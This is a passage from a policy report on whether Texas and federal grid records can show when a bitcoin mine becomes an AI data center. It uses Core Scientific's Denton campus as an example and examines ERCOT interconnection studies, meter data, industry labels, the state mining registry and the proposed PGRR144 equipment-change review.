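| 298 MW | Mining period | Total power available to the mine | Data Center Map |
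| 394 MW | Late 2024 | Power available to the site after expansion | Data Center Dynamics |
| 260 MW | February 2025 | Computing load contracted at the site | Jain |
| 8 MW | May 2025 | First billable capacity used for AI | Epoch AI |
| 67 MW | December 2025 | Billable capacity in three buildings | Epoch AI |
| 131 MW | February and March 2026 | Estimated IT power of the AI halls in operation | Epoch AI |
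| 262 MW | July 2026 | Estimated IT power of seven completed buildings | Epoch AI |

The 394 MW is a ceiling for the whole site, including cooling, electrical losses and any buildings that Core Scientific adds later. The 260 MW covers only the computers that CoreWeave may install. The ratio of about 1.5 would be a poor PUE for a new AI site, so some of the 394 MW is probably spare. Core Scientific plans to use part of it for an eighth hall. A Texas building filing describes a $110 million project to fit out the hall by May 2027, and Epoch AI expects this to raise the site's IT power to 282 MW.

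Epoch AI's figures differ from both of these because they track the progress of construction. The early figures count billable capacity, while the later ones count the IT power of halls in operation. For the end of December 2025, Epoch AI records 67 billable megawatts and notes that half the campus was energized. If that means half of the contracted capacity, about 130 MW already had power. In that case, the apparent doubling between December and February may be due as much to the change of measure as to new construction.

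The close match between 262 MW and the contracted 260 MW is also weaker confirmation than it seems. The two figures are not independent, because Epoch AI relied partly on Core Scientific's statement that the campus was operational by the middle of the year. Neither figure is a meter reading, and a hall with 40 MW of IT power draws less when its chips are idle.

Denton's power connection was listed at 394 MW in both November 2024 and July 2026. Over that period, Epoch AI estimates, the site went from no AI computing to about 253,000 H100-equivalents. Counting the full 394 MW as AI power would have given a figure almost 50 times too high in May 2025, but only 1.5 times too high in July 2026, because much more of the site's AI capacity had been built by then.

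An older figure for the grid connection would not have helped much. If the 394 MW includes the 72 MW expansion, the mine already had access to about 322 MW, and the connection grew by only 22% during the conversion. Even the 298 MW that Data Center Map lists could supply 262 MW of computers at a PUE of about 1.14, which an efficient site can achieve. All seven buildings were running before the planned transmission upgrades were due to start. Denton may therefore have become one of the larger AI sites in the United States mostly on power that the mine already had.

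## What do grid records say about how a site uses its power?

Public sources listed Denton's connection as 394 MW both before and after the site switched to AI, so no one could have detected the change from that number alone. Large sites also have other records. The customer fills in a technical survey, the utility reads a meter, and the grid operator keeps a computer model of the network in which a large load can be labeled by industry.

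Since 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has collected labels that separate AI from bitcoin mining at some sites, so the common view that grid records cannot distinguish the two is partly out of date in Texas. ERCOT keeps the labels confidential, and none of them separates AI training from inference.

Utilities hold many of the records. They used to handle every new connection themselves, whatever its size, according to ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026). In Texas, each transmission company (the owner of the high-voltage lines in its area) ran its own process until March 2022, when ERCOT began coordinating requests from large sites, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). A mine that connected before then may have left most of its paperwork with the local utility.

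### The connection request and study

A new site that will draw at least 75 MW, or an existing site that adds that much, must go through ERCOT's study process. The customer gives its information to the transmission company, which submits it to ERCOT. ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2025), which took effect in December 2025, requires engineering data and a commissioning plan that lists the steps to the site's maximum demand and the date of each. The transmission company must update the file within ten business days after the customer reports a material change, and must keep the plan current until the site reaches full demand. For a campus that opens hall by hall, the plan is a better guide to demand over the next year or two than the contracted maximum.

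The most revealing document is a technical survey, which ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page lists as mandatory for every large request. ERCOT (2025) adopted the current 69-question version in December. The applicant picks a type of load from a menu and adds a description. It must also supply a typical daily load curve, the cooling method, the shares of power that go to computers and to cooling, and details of any batteries and generators. Most mines have no batteries or generators, so the answers about those would also help to identify a mine.

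Two questions are closely related to the site's workload. One is how much computing the site could move to a data center outside ERCOT if it lost power. The other is how far and how fast demand will swing because of the "anticipated application or machine learning computational process". A grid engineer could probably use honest answers to tell a mine from an AI training center. But applicants typically answer before the site is running, so their answers are forecasts. None of the 69 questions covers the tenant's name, the number of AI chips or the split between training and inference.

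In the study, engineers simulate the grid with the new load attached. They check whether lines would overload, whether protective equipment could handle a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. They need to know how the load behaves electrically, but what it computes matters only if it affects that behavior. The final report goes only to ERCOT and the transmission companies directly affected, though the customer may get a redacted copy.

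In 2026 ERCOT added a process called Batch Zero, which studies a group of requests together. Customers and utilities had to support their claims with sworn statements. The paperwork sorts some projects into "load types" C to G according to the rule under which they qualify for the batch, so a Type E project could be a mine, an AI campus or a steel mill.

### The service agreement

After the study, the customer and the transmission company sign an agreement to connect the site. ERCOT usually doesn't need a copy if the site has no power plant. Instead, the transmission company has to confirm that the parties have signed, that the money is in place and that construction can start. It must also confirm that the customer has accepted a continuing duty to keep its demand within the levels in the commissioning plan and to report changes in the load's "composition, technology, or parameters".

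The second duty could make the agreement useful for tracking changes of use, although the report goes to the transmission company and not to the public. Municipal and cooperative utilities can replace all these confirmations with a letter telling ERCOT that they intend to connect the load. ERCOT's record of the agreement for a site like Denton may therefore be a single letter.

The agreement names the utility's customer, which at Denton is Core Scientific. It may not name CoreWeave, and it probably does not name the company that rents the chips.

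### The meter

The settlement meter records how much energy crosses the connection point in each 15-minute interval, so that the utility and the retailer can bill for it. A reading of 25 megawatt-hours means the site drew 100 MW on average. Moorty, describing ERCOT's arrangements for sites that share a connection with a power plant, says the utility installs and maintains the meter. The bill at these sites depends on the net flow, so a campus that used 300 MW while its own plant produced 200 MW would show up as a 100 MW load.

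ERCOT also receives more frequent readings from large sites, at intervals of ten seconds or less, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025), which compares the rules of seven American utilities and grid operators. These readings help ERCOT run the grid from moment to moment. Like the settlement data, they measure power and don't describe the computing.

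Outsiders can't obtain either kind of reading for a named site without the customer's permission. The version of ERCOT's protocols issued in August (ERCOT, 2026) protects metered data that would identify a particular customer and sets no end date for that protection. ERCOT protects data for a whole electricity retailer for 180 days, then posts it by zone and interval. If a retailer has only one large customer in a zone, outsiders could roughly estimate that customer's use from the posted data, but most retailers' totals combine many customers.

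### The network model and its industry labels

To run the grid, ERCOT calculates where power will flow using a network model, a digital description of the lines, transformers and loads. Transmission companies supply the load data, as ERCOT's *Data/Modeling* (2025) explains. The model represents demand as "Load Points". According to ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2024), a Load Point can be one customer or a group of customers behind the same transformer, and it has no minimum size. A single Load Point could therefore cover only part of a large campus, or more than one business.

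Until recently, a Load Point did not need to carry any information about its use. ERCOT's *Interconnection Requirements for Large Loads and Modeling Standards* (2024) changed this by introducing a standard for identifying and classifying sites with a peak demand of 25 MW or more at a common substation. The state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, approved the rule in May 2025. The 25 MW threshold is a third of the one for the connection study, so the rule covers many mid-sized mines.

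ERCOT asked for the first labels by September 1, 2025. Under its *Initial collection of end-use industry classification for Load Points* (2025), transmission companies had to check all their Load Points and enter an "end-use industry classification" for those that met the size criteria. Owners of private networks, where loads share a connection with a power plant, filled in a similar form. ERCOT's *Review of end-use industry classification for Load Points* (2026) now gives transmission companies until April 1 each year to label loads that reached 25 MW during the previous year. Owners of private networks have three months from the day a load reaches 25 MW. A transmission company could therefore take up to 15 months to label a mine that reached 25 MW in January.

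Section 3.10.7.2 of the protocols governs these labels, but neither notice lists the permitted categories, so the notices don't show whether an AI hall and a bitcoin mine would get different labels or both count as data centers. Until that is clear, the classification is firm evidence only that ERCOT collects information about industries.

Access is limited. Transmission companies work from a restricted folder, and private-network owners need a digital certificate to open theirs. Some of the model's other data is less secret because ERCOT's protocols do not protect load-flow cases, the grid snapshots that planners use. These cases can include the estimated peak demand of any load. However, ERCOT may treat the link between a Load Point and a single large customer as critical infrastructure information. An outsider might therefore learn that a customer near a certain substation draws 300 MW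 without learning who it is or what it does.

### The list that separates AI from mining

ERCOT keeps a clearer set of labels for customers that take part in demand response, which means that they cut their power use when the grid needs it. Some of them have contracts to do so in emergencies. Others register as "Load Resources", which respond to instructions from ERCOT or to automatic relays that detect trouble on the grid. ERCOT has one list of 39 types for both groups, ranging from car dealerships to steel plants, though one of the types, for generators, applies only to the emergency contracts. Five of the types are for data centers:

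- artificial intelligence
- cloud computing and storage
- crypto mining
- financial processing
- other, with a description in the operator's own words

Emergency participants have had to choose a type from the list since the contract period that began in June 2025. ERCOT planned to add the same list to its registration system for Load Resources around that time.

This list shows that grid records can distinguish between uses, at least for the sites it covers. It separates AI from conventional cloud computing, which would be hard to do from a site's megawatts or a satellite image. But it covers only customers that offer to reduce their demand. A miner can switch off machines and lose little more than the income from those minutes, whereas an AI tenant usually wants continuous service. The list is therefore likely to be more complete for mines than for AI sites.

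Texas has two other official categories for computing sites. One is mining facilities, which must register with the Public Utility Commission of Texas (*PUCurrenT*, 2025). The other is "Large Computational Loads", a group that includes mines, for which ERCOT was drafting modeling rules in 2026.

### What the labels leave out

A label works best when a site does only one thing. On the demand-response list, the operator selects a type for each resource it registers, without giving percentages. If it registers a campus with 100 MW of mining and 100 MW of AI as one resource, either label will be wrong for half of the power. The operator could register the two parts separately or use the free-text entry, but an analyst could not count on that. Percentages would matter most for companies such as TeraWulf that run mines and AI halls on the same campus.

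The terms operators use add to the problem. IREN, which mines bitcoin and also rents out AI computing, told ERCOT in March 2026 that it owned 650 MW of "operating data centers" in the region. IREN's *PGRR Comments* (2026) concerned connection rules, so the company had no particular reason to divide the total by use. But if an official copied that description into a record with a single data-center category, the record would not distinguish mining from AI.

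The AI category covers both training and inference, which is understandable because ERCOT mainly needs to know how a load will respond in an emergency. The party that registers with ERCOT may also be a host that doesn't know which of the two is running. The published list of types has no place for the tenant's name either.

The public cannot see even these limited labels because ERCOT treats the demand-response entries as confidential, though it may use the totals in presentations and answers to data requests. Its protocols also protect information that could identify a customer, including name, address, past electricity use, expected pattern of use and contract terms.

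Power plant developers get much less privacy than data center developers. When a developer asks for a full study of a new plant, the county, fuel, capacity and expected opening date stop being protected within two business days. An outsider can therefore learn that someone plans a 300 MW gas plant in a certain county, but has no similar right to learn about a 300 MW AI campus next door. A basic public list of data centers would mostly contain the kind of information that ERCOT already releases about generators.

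In 2024 a group of Texas steel mills sought still more secrecy. They proposed that ERCOT classify any information from a transmission company about a Load Point or large load as critical infrastructure information. ERCOT rejected the proposal as overbroad because such information is not a detailed design of the system that produces and delivers power. It added that it already had to keep some information about large loads confidential to protect customers.

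ERCOT can give protected information to the state commission under the commission's rules, and a customer can authorize the release of its own data. A public registry might therefore get the labels through a regulator or with the operators' consent, without new measurements.

### ERCOT's totals by type

The main public record of large connections is a chart that ERCOT updates every month. It sorts projects into five groups according to their progress:

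1. no study submitted to ERCOT
2. study under review by ERCOT
3. studies approved
4. approved to draw power but not yet operating
5. observed drawing power at some point since 2022

The last group totaled 5,302 MW on November 18, 2025, about 2% of the total for all groups. Most of the rest had not reached the stage where ERCOT reviews a study. The chart therefore mainly shows what developers have requested, and many of those projects may never be built.

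The chart's groups say nothing about use, but ERCOT and the state commission also publish totals by type from time to time.

| Date | What the total covers | Data centers | Mining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Observed demand | 1,400 MW | 3,700 MW | Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* |
| October 2025 | 189,000 MW of requests | Nearly 69% | Not given separately | Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) |
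| December 2025 | About 226,000 MW of requests | 72.9% | 8.8% | Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* |
| May 2026 | About 438,000 MW of requests | About 89% | Not given separately | Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations* |

In early 2025, the mines that ERCOT could identify drew more than two and a half times as much power as the data centers. But by December, developers had requested about eight times as much power for data centers as for mining. Another 1.2% of the requested power, about 2,700 MW, was for projects that combined the two, and Wang doesn't say how those projects would split their power between the two uses. Applying the proportions in these requests to sites already running would have greatly overestimated how much of their power went to data centers.

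Some official totals do not separate Bitcoin mines from other data centers. In May 2025, *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reported that "data center/crypto" made up over 90% of the large loads that ERCOT had approved to draw power. Utilities can separate the two when asked. For ERCOT's 2026 transmission plan, they forecast about 228,420 MW of large data centers, excluding mining, by 2032 and listed mining separately at several thousand megawatts, according to Texas Scorecard.

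Approved power is also a poor guide to power in use. Gravois put the approved large loads at 6,779 MW. The highest demand observed at each site added up to 4,616 MW, but the most the sites had drawn at once was 3,352 MW, about half the approved amount. In Butler's figures, ERCOT had approved 2,805 MW for data centers, and the highest demand it had observed from them was 1,397 MW, also about half.

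A much larger gap in the February 2025 figures was the 23,954 MW that Butler listed as "Unknown NOIE Demand", which ERCOT could not classify by use. NOIE stands for "non-opt-in entity", which in Texas means a municipal or cooperative utility that has not opened its area to competing electricity retailers. The unknown demand was larger than all the identified categories together, including oil and gas and heavy industry. It equaled 28% of the highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid, so it probably included homes and ordinary businesses as well as large sites. Some of it may have been computing, but the figure does not show how much.

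Denton gets its power through a municipal utility, so it may have been in this group. It probably wasn't among the identified data centers, because the 1,397 MW of observed data-center demand excludes municipal and cooperative areas but nearly equals the 1,400 MW that Butler gives for all data centers. The site was still a mine in February 2025, three months before its first AI hall opened, so ERCOT might have recognized it as one from other records and included it in the 3,700 MW of mining. Butler's presentation doesn't list individual sites, so it doesn't show how Denton was classified.

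The industry labels should have reduced the unknown group since then. In its notices, ERCOT asks all transmission companies for labels, with no exception for those owned by cities or cooperatives.

### Records outside Texas

California divides the work differently. Utilities process the connection requests, and the grid operator, CAISO, mainly checks that these fit its transmission plans and won't make the grid unreliable, according to its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026). Someone looking for a site's intended use there would have to start with the local utility.

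Dominion, the main utility in the data-center region of Northern Virginia, treats sites of 50 MW or more as large and can include smaller ones. Zahedi and colleagues report that it requires customers to state their type of load, and that it requires permanent meters that record power and electrical disturbances in fine detail, with logs going back at least 90 days. They found no such requirement in ERCOT's public documents. Dominion may therefore have better measurements than ERCOT of how a site behaves, but the load types in its files are no easier for the public to see than those in Texas. Ameren, a Midwestern utility, has no fixed size threshold and asks for a ten-year demand forecast and any unusual operating characteristics.

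The planned national registration won't by itself distinguish mines from AI campuses, because the definition NERC (2026) presented to ERCOT's working group in August still puts them in the same category.

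## What changes in official records when a mine is converted?

A bitcoin mine can become an AI data center without any change in the official figures for its grid connection. In Texas, the main grid review starts when a customer asks for more power or a new connection point, and an owner who only replaces mining machines with AI servers may need neither. The grid categories introduced in 2026 don't show the switch either, because they group mines with AI sites. Texas keeps a registry of large mines, but a site can leave it once its last mining machines are gone.

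### What starts a grid review

Senate Bill 6, which Texas legislators passed in May 2025, directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) to set standards for connecting large electricity customers. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, applies the standards only to customers "requesting a new or expanded interconnection" at sites whose total load would exceed 75 MW. The commission may set a lower threshold if it finds one necessary.

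The 75 MW threshold applies to the whole site, not to the amount added, so the law covers a 300 MW mine that asks for another 10 MW. It doesn't cover a 300 MW mine that replaces every computer but stays at 300 MW, because the owner has not asked for a new or larger connection.

The law requires the customers it covers to tell their utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas, show that they control the land, and describe any backup generators that could meet at least half of the site's demand. It does not list the type of computing as a required disclosure. The generator details could still help reveal a conversion, but the law doesn't require them from an owner who converts an older mine without asking for more power.

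Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to make sure that, in a grid emergency, they can cut off most high-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025. The exemption for older customers depends on the connection date, so a mine connected in 2022 would apparently keep it after switching to AI.

The commission adopted the connection standards on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power.

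ERCOT's own study has a higher threshold for existing sites, because the 75 MW counts only the amount added. Existing large sites also need a study if they add a connection point on another circuit or move to one, according to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2026), a committee document that reproduces the rules. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives July 11, 2026, as the starting date of the Batch Zero process. ERCOT began grouping projects because studying them one at a time had become slow and repetitive, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

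The table applies both sets of rules to a 200 MW mine.

| Change at the mine | Senate Bill 6 standards | ERCOT study |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 MW for AI halls | Apply | Required |
| Adds 50 MW for AI halls | Apply | Not required |
| Keeps 200 MW but moves to a different circuit | May apply, if the move counts as a new connection | Required |
| Keeps 200 MW and the same connection, and replaces all its machines with AI servers | Don't apply | Not required |

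Core Scientific's expansion at Denton came before these rules, but it shows why it matters whether a threshold applies to the added load or the site's total. The planned 72 MW addition would have been just too small for an ERCOT study, but Senate Bill 6 would have covered it because the site's total was far above 75 MW. At Soluna's Kati campus, the need for a study may depend on the wiring. If the company moves the mine's 83 MW to an AI building, ERCOT's rules require a study only if that building is on a different circuit from the mine, although the campus total stays the same either way.

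The information ERCOT collects also depends on whether a study takes place. Applicants for a study have to complete ERCOT's technical survey, which covers load type, cooling and computing. After a conversion that needs no study, ERCOT may have only the answers the mine gave when it first connected, if it gave any.

For its studies, ERCOT uses dynamic models, which are computer models of how a site's equipment reacts to sudden changes on the grid. If an owner changes the equipment so much that an earlier model is no longer valid, it must notify its utility and supply a new one, even if the site's megawatts stay the same. The utility then passes the new model to ERCOT. Replacing mining machines with servers on battery backup would probably trigger this requirement. But a mine that connected years ago may never have supplied a model, and a new one would show the site's electrical behavior, not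 its tenant or type of computing.

### Why mines and AI sites share a category

Grid operators group mines with AI sites because both can stop drawing power from the grid very quickly. When a short circuit occurs on a power line, voltage nearby drops until protective equipment isolates the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Computing equipment is sensitive to such dips, so a site may disconnect or switch to backup power. If many sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand.

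On July 22, 2026, data centers on Dominion's network in Northern Virginia cut their demand by roughly 3,800 MW after a fault, although the protective equipment had cleared the fault as expected, according to *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer (Meier, 2026).

ERCOT responded to this risk with "ride-through" rules, which require large computing sites to stay connected during brief disturbances. The commission approved the rules on July 9 and they took effect on August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). A site that fails to stay connected has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out, according to an engineering firm quoted by Utility Dive. The site faces no immediate penalty, but ERCOT can immediately disconnect any site that poses an imminent risk to the grid.

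ERCOT created the category of Large Computational Load for the sites the rules cover. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) defines it as a site with a peak demand of at least 75 MW, where at least half of the demand comes from power-electronic equipment, "specifically computational load, such as data centers and cryptocurrency mining facilities". Power-electronic equipment draws electricity through fast-switching converters, like the power supplies in both mining machines and AI servers. A 200 MW mine is therefore a Large Computational Load before, during and after its conversion.

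NERC's planned national category, the Computational Load Site, also combines the two, although its definition refers to what the computers do. In the August draft that Meier presented, a site belongs to the category if it meets two conditions:

1. It primarily contains information technology used for software services, AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining, or other data-center computing.
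2. It gets its power through equipment connected to the bulk power system, the high-voltage network that NERC's standards cover.

Any one of the listed uses is enough to put a site in the category, so being in it doesn't show whether the site runs AI. A companion draft standard could be more informative because it would require planners to collect the amount or percentage of computing equipment at each site and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)". Owners would update this data at least every 13 months and after a "qualified change".

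Each regional planner would publish its own definition of a qualified change. If a planner included replacing mining machines with AI servers, a conversion would start a new study even with no change in megawatts. But the word "or" might allow an owner to describe only how the load will behave electrically. The final requirements may also differ from the August draft.

Engineers use similar groupings in their simulations. In December 2025, NERC's large-load working group released a model that can represent data centers, cryptocurrency mines or electric-vehicle charging, according to slides from the regional reliability organization Texas RE (2026). The group also planned a technical reference on possible ways to distinguish types of computing facility, so it doesn't treat them all as electrically identical.

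Google commented on ERCOT's definition in December 2025, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, raised concerns about it in February 2026. ERCOT changed only the name. The original term, "Large Electronic Load", had the same initials as an existing ERCOT term.

Factory owners, by contrast, have an interest in keeping computing sites in a separate category. In its August comments, Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large industrial customers, argued that ERCOT should limit new modeling duties to computing sites because they contain similar, modular electronic equipment that responds in a fairly uniform way. That description fits a building full of identical machines better than a mixed campus, where an AI hall with batteries may react to a voltage dip quite differently from the mine next to it.

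### The proposed review of equipment changes

ERCOT has proposed a rule that would partly address conversions that leave a site's megawatts unchanged. Planning Guide Revision Request 144 (PGRR144) would require a review when an existing Large Computational Load (LCL) changes its equipment or operation in a way that could affect ride-through. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) says the purpose is to evaluate significant changes "even if the size of the LCL remains unchanged".

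Before the change, the company would submit a new dynamic model and simulation results comparing the site's behavior before and after. One test simulates the site with no disturbance, and another applies high and low voltages. Models of power converters would also need to be checked against tests of real hardware. ERCOT would have ten business days to review the results and could take up to twenty more. It could approve the change, approve it subject to further study, or reject it if the site would no longer meet the ride-through rules.

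A conversion from mining to AI would probably need this review because it replaces thousands of power supplies and usually adds batteries and more cooling equipment, all of which can change how the site responds to a voltage dip. A change of tenant, or a switch from training to inference on the same chips, is less certain to qualify. The proposal also refers to "operating behavior" but lists no examples, and the company would have to recognize that the change was significant before submitting anything.

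The review would not cover mines below 75 MW. It also would not give the public a record of conversions, because ERCOT treats dynamic models as protected information. But ERCOT would at least learn when something important had changed at the site.

Mining and data-center companies both objected to parts of the plan. Hut 8 raised concerns in March and suggested revisions as a compromise. According to slides ERCOT (2026) prepared in April, the Data Center Coalition asked for a transition of one to two years to develop the more detailed models, because equipment suppliers were unfamiliar with the required software and regarded some designs as trade secrets.

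The coalition later asked ERCOT to give up its power to reject changes at sites already in operation, and to call those changes "updates" instead of "modifications". ERCOT refused both requests, replying that it would review only future changes, before companies made them. It did accept a smaller point, and slides from June (ERCOT, 2026) show that it reworded the duty to fall on the party proposing the change, not on a company seeking a new connection. At a hosted site, that party could presumably be the tenant when it replaces its own servers.

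ERCOT's power of rejection applies only to sites subject to the ride-through rules, a limit that could matter for old mines. In April, members of an ERCOT committee discussed exemptions based on a site's date. If a converted mine kept such an exemption, ERCOT could review the change but could not reject it on these grounds.

An ERCOT committee recommended PGRR144 on August 26, with three members opposed. One of them, the industrial gas company Air Liquide, objected to the cost of extending some modeling requirements to ordinary factories. According to the status page for ERCOT's *PGRR144* (2026), the board recommended approval on September 15, and the state commission had not yet decided in late October. If the commission approves it, the proposal would take effect at the start of the following month.

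### The Texas mining registry

Texas also has a registry specifically for cryptocurrency mines. The legislature required it in a 2023 law, Senate Bill 1929, and PUCT set the details in November 2024. *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* contains the final rule and PUCT's replies to companies that wanted changes.

A mine in the ERCOT region must register as a "large flexible load" if the whole site requires more than 75 MW and at least 10% of its peak demand is interruptible. Under the rule, load is interruptible if the operator can choose to switch it off because of high prices or grid conditions, or during the monthly summer peaks, when large customers cut their use to reduce their transmission charges. New mines must register within one working day after their electricity service begins, and existing mines had until February 1, 2025.

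A mining facility, for this purpose, is any facility that uses electronic equipment to add virtual currency transactions to a distributed ledger. The definition sets no minimum share for mining, so a large data center with a few racks of mining machines can count as one, but it must register only if it also meets the other two tests.

| Part of the registration | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|
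| Company | Legal name, parent companies, principals and all business names |
| Contacts | Business address, phone and email; the regulatory contact's name, title and details, and whether that person is on the company's staff |
| Legal status | Form of business and documents filed with the Texas Secretary of State |
| Location | Each facility's name, address and county |
| Property | The property owner, and the lessor or host |
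| Buildings | Size in square feet, and whether the infrastructure is fixed or movable, open or enclosed |
| Grid connection | Transmission and distribution companies, load zone (ERCOT's pricing area) and the site's electric service identifier |
| Future demand | Expected peak load in MW for each of the next five years |
| Flexibility | Percentage of site load that is interruptible |
| Past use | Previous year's actual peak in MW and total consumption in MWh |

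The operator must also submit a signed affidavit affirming that the company may do business in Texas, that the information is complete and correct, and that the company will report changes promptly and comply with the law. In the same affidavit, the operator confirms that the company has told its transmission and distribution companies about its compliance with the rule.

These fields are more useful than a megawatt figure alone for finding out who controls a site. The commission wanted company names partly because ERCOT had trouble tracking mines that changed owners or operators. But no field shows how many megawatts go to mining, and none covers AI servers. The commission also removed a proposed question about backup generators, to stay closer to the law and reduce paperwork. The answers might have helped to identify conversions.

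If any of the information changes, the operator must amend the registration within 30 days. The mining company MARA wanted to report only "material" changes, but the commission considered that term too vague. The operator must also renew the registration by March 1 each year. To renew, it can either resubmit everything or update the peak loads and consumption and confirm that the rest is still correct.

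Failing to comply is a Class A violation. MARA and the power company Vistra preferred Class C, which has a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation per day, but the commission doubted this would be enough to influence such large companies. An unregistered mine can keep operating, because the penalty is the rule's only sanction.

The public can't search the registry. The commission collects the data through an internal system and shares it with ERCOT. It told MARA and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, that it would not disclose competitively sensitive information unless the law required it. It also said that most of the information was already public in various places. MARA had wanted to delete nearly all the questions about individual facilities because it said those questions offered little of value.

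Vistra objected more fundamentally that the law called for registration of large flexible loads in general, not only mines, and asked the commission to start again. The commission replied that the law clearly requires mines to register and does not address whether anyone else should. If the commission had agreed with Vistra, a converted mine with flexible demand might have stayed in the registry. The Sierra Club suggested encouraging smaller mines to register voluntarily, but the commission declined because the law sets a threshold of 75 MW and staff would have to manage incomplete data.

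### Satoshi Energy's three requests

Satoshi Energy, a company that works with bitcoin miners, asked the commission for a way to determine how much of a site's load was for mining, with regular updates. It proposed that only sites where mining made up at least half of the load should have to register. It also asked for a formal way to deregister a site whose owner had switched to another use.

The commission rejected the first two requests together. It reasoned that the legislature had already defined a mining facility and decided which ones must register, so the commission could not exempt a facility that met the definition. That is a good reason to reject the 50% threshold, which would have excluded some sites that the law covers. It is a weaker reason to reject the request for a breakdown of load, because asking each operator for its mining megawatts would not have exempted anyone, and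 the commission was already requiring other details about each facility.

The commission explained the decision better elsewhere in its reply. It said the law was meant to provide information for grid reliability, and that the relevant information was how much load a site could interrupt. It therefore set the 10% minimum for interruptible load, partly to avoid registering a largely inflexible site that did only a little mining. It acknowledged that some interruptible load may not be related to mining.

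The commission thought a formal procedure for removing converted sites was unnecessary. An operator that stops mining can let its registration lapse. It might also be able to give up the registration by submitting an update, depending on how the online system worked. The commission considered this a practical matter that did not belong in the rule.

### A 200 MW site with 20 MW of mining

Suppose a 200 MW mine has replaced most of its mining machines with AI servers. It now has 20 MW of mining that can be interrupted and 180 MW of AI servers that must run continuously. Both figures include cooling.

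The site still has to register because its total load is above 75 MW and its interruptible share is exactly 10% (20 ÷ 200). The operator reports peak load and electricity consumption for the whole site, because the form has no place to separate mining from AI. Anyone who used the registry to add up mining capacity would therefore count 200 MW for this site instead of 20 MW.

| Record | All mining | 20 MW mining, 180 MW AI | All AI |
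|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted power | 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| ERCOT category | Large Computational Load | Large Computational Load | Large Computational Load |
| Mining registry | 200 MW | 200 MW | Registration may lapse |
| Actual mining | 200 MW | 20 MW | None |

If the original mine could switch off nearly all its load, its registration would have shown an interruptible share close to 100%. That share would have fallen to 10% as the AI halls opened, and the operator would have had to report each change within 30 days. A falling interruptible share with a steady peak load would suggest a conversion, especially if the site description also changed from movable containers to enclosed buildings.

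But the percentage can include AI servers as well as mining machines. If the AI tenant agreed to let the operator switch off 30 MW of its servers when prices were high, the site would report 50 MW of interruptible load, or 25%. An official who assumed all of it was mining would count 50 MW of mining when the site had only 20 MW.

Near the 10% limit, a small change in equipment can affect the status of the whole site. If the operator of a 200 MW site replaced 1 MW of mining machines with AI servers, the interruptible share would fall from 10% to 9.5%, and the site would no longer meet the test for registration.

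When the last mining machines are removed, the site is no longer a mining facility and the operator can let the registration expire. The registry's total then falls by 200 MW although only 20 MW of mining has ended, and the AI site disappears from the registry just as it reaches full size. A registration can also lapse because the mine closed or became less flexible, or because the operator missed the deadline, and the lapse doesn't show which reason applies.

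Commission staff may also take almost 11 months to notify ERCOT that a converted mine's registration has lapsed. Registrations expire on March 1 if operators don't renew them, but staff have until December 31 to identify the missing renewals and until January 31 to send ERCOT the list.

### Federal and state surveys

A regular mandatory survey could collect data from operators even if they had not asked for more power. The EIA, the federal energy statistics office, tried this with miners in early 2024. It obtained emergency clearance for a mandatory survey of their electricity use, which allowed it to skip the usual public comment period.

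The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council sued in federal court in Texas that February. The court temporarily blocked the survey, and in March the EIA agreed to end it and destroy the answers it had already received. The agency could still propose a mining survey through the normal procedure, which allows time for comments.

The EIA began voluntary pilot studies of data centers in 2026 and plans a mandatory survey of them. A company partway through a conversion could belong in both a mining survey and a data-center survey. Unless the forms ask how many megawatts go to each use, the agency could count the same electricity twice or assign all of it to one industry.

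Texas began collecting its own information on data centers in August 2026, after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid. By then, ERCOT had about 474,000 MW of connection requests, more than five times the state's record peak demand. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose the required information.

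According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order calls for details of each project's owners and controlling interests, expected electricity use, power supply, cooling technology, water use and public subsidies. The cooling details might help distinguish an AI site from a mine. ERCOT expected to verify about 250 to 300 projects, totaling roughly 200,000 MW of load, and to report later in 2026.

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether projects of about 75 MW or more qualify for Batch Zero. The second collects information about the community impact of computing sites of about 25 MW or more, but only those that have not yet started drawing power. A working mine that keeps its existing connection and replaces its machines with AI servers would not have to provide this information.

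## Can the pattern of electricity use reveal the workload?

Replacing mining machines with AI servers may leave a site's paperwork unchanged, but it changes how the site draws power. A mine draws nearly constant power and shuts down when electricity is expensive. A large training run can make a site's demand rise and fall by tens of megawatts every few seconds, so an analyst with fast enough measurements could recognize some training runs. But ordinary 15-minute meter readings average these swings away, and operators are learning to smooth them out before they reach the grid. Inference is harder to recognize than training, no matter how often power is measured.

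The table gives the usual pattern for each workload. Engineers have observed some of these patterns at whole sites and others only in chips or racks. A pattern that is obvious in one rack may look different at the site's grid connection.

| Use | Usual pattern | Scale of the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Nearly flat, with deep cuts when power is expensive | Sites on the Texas grid |
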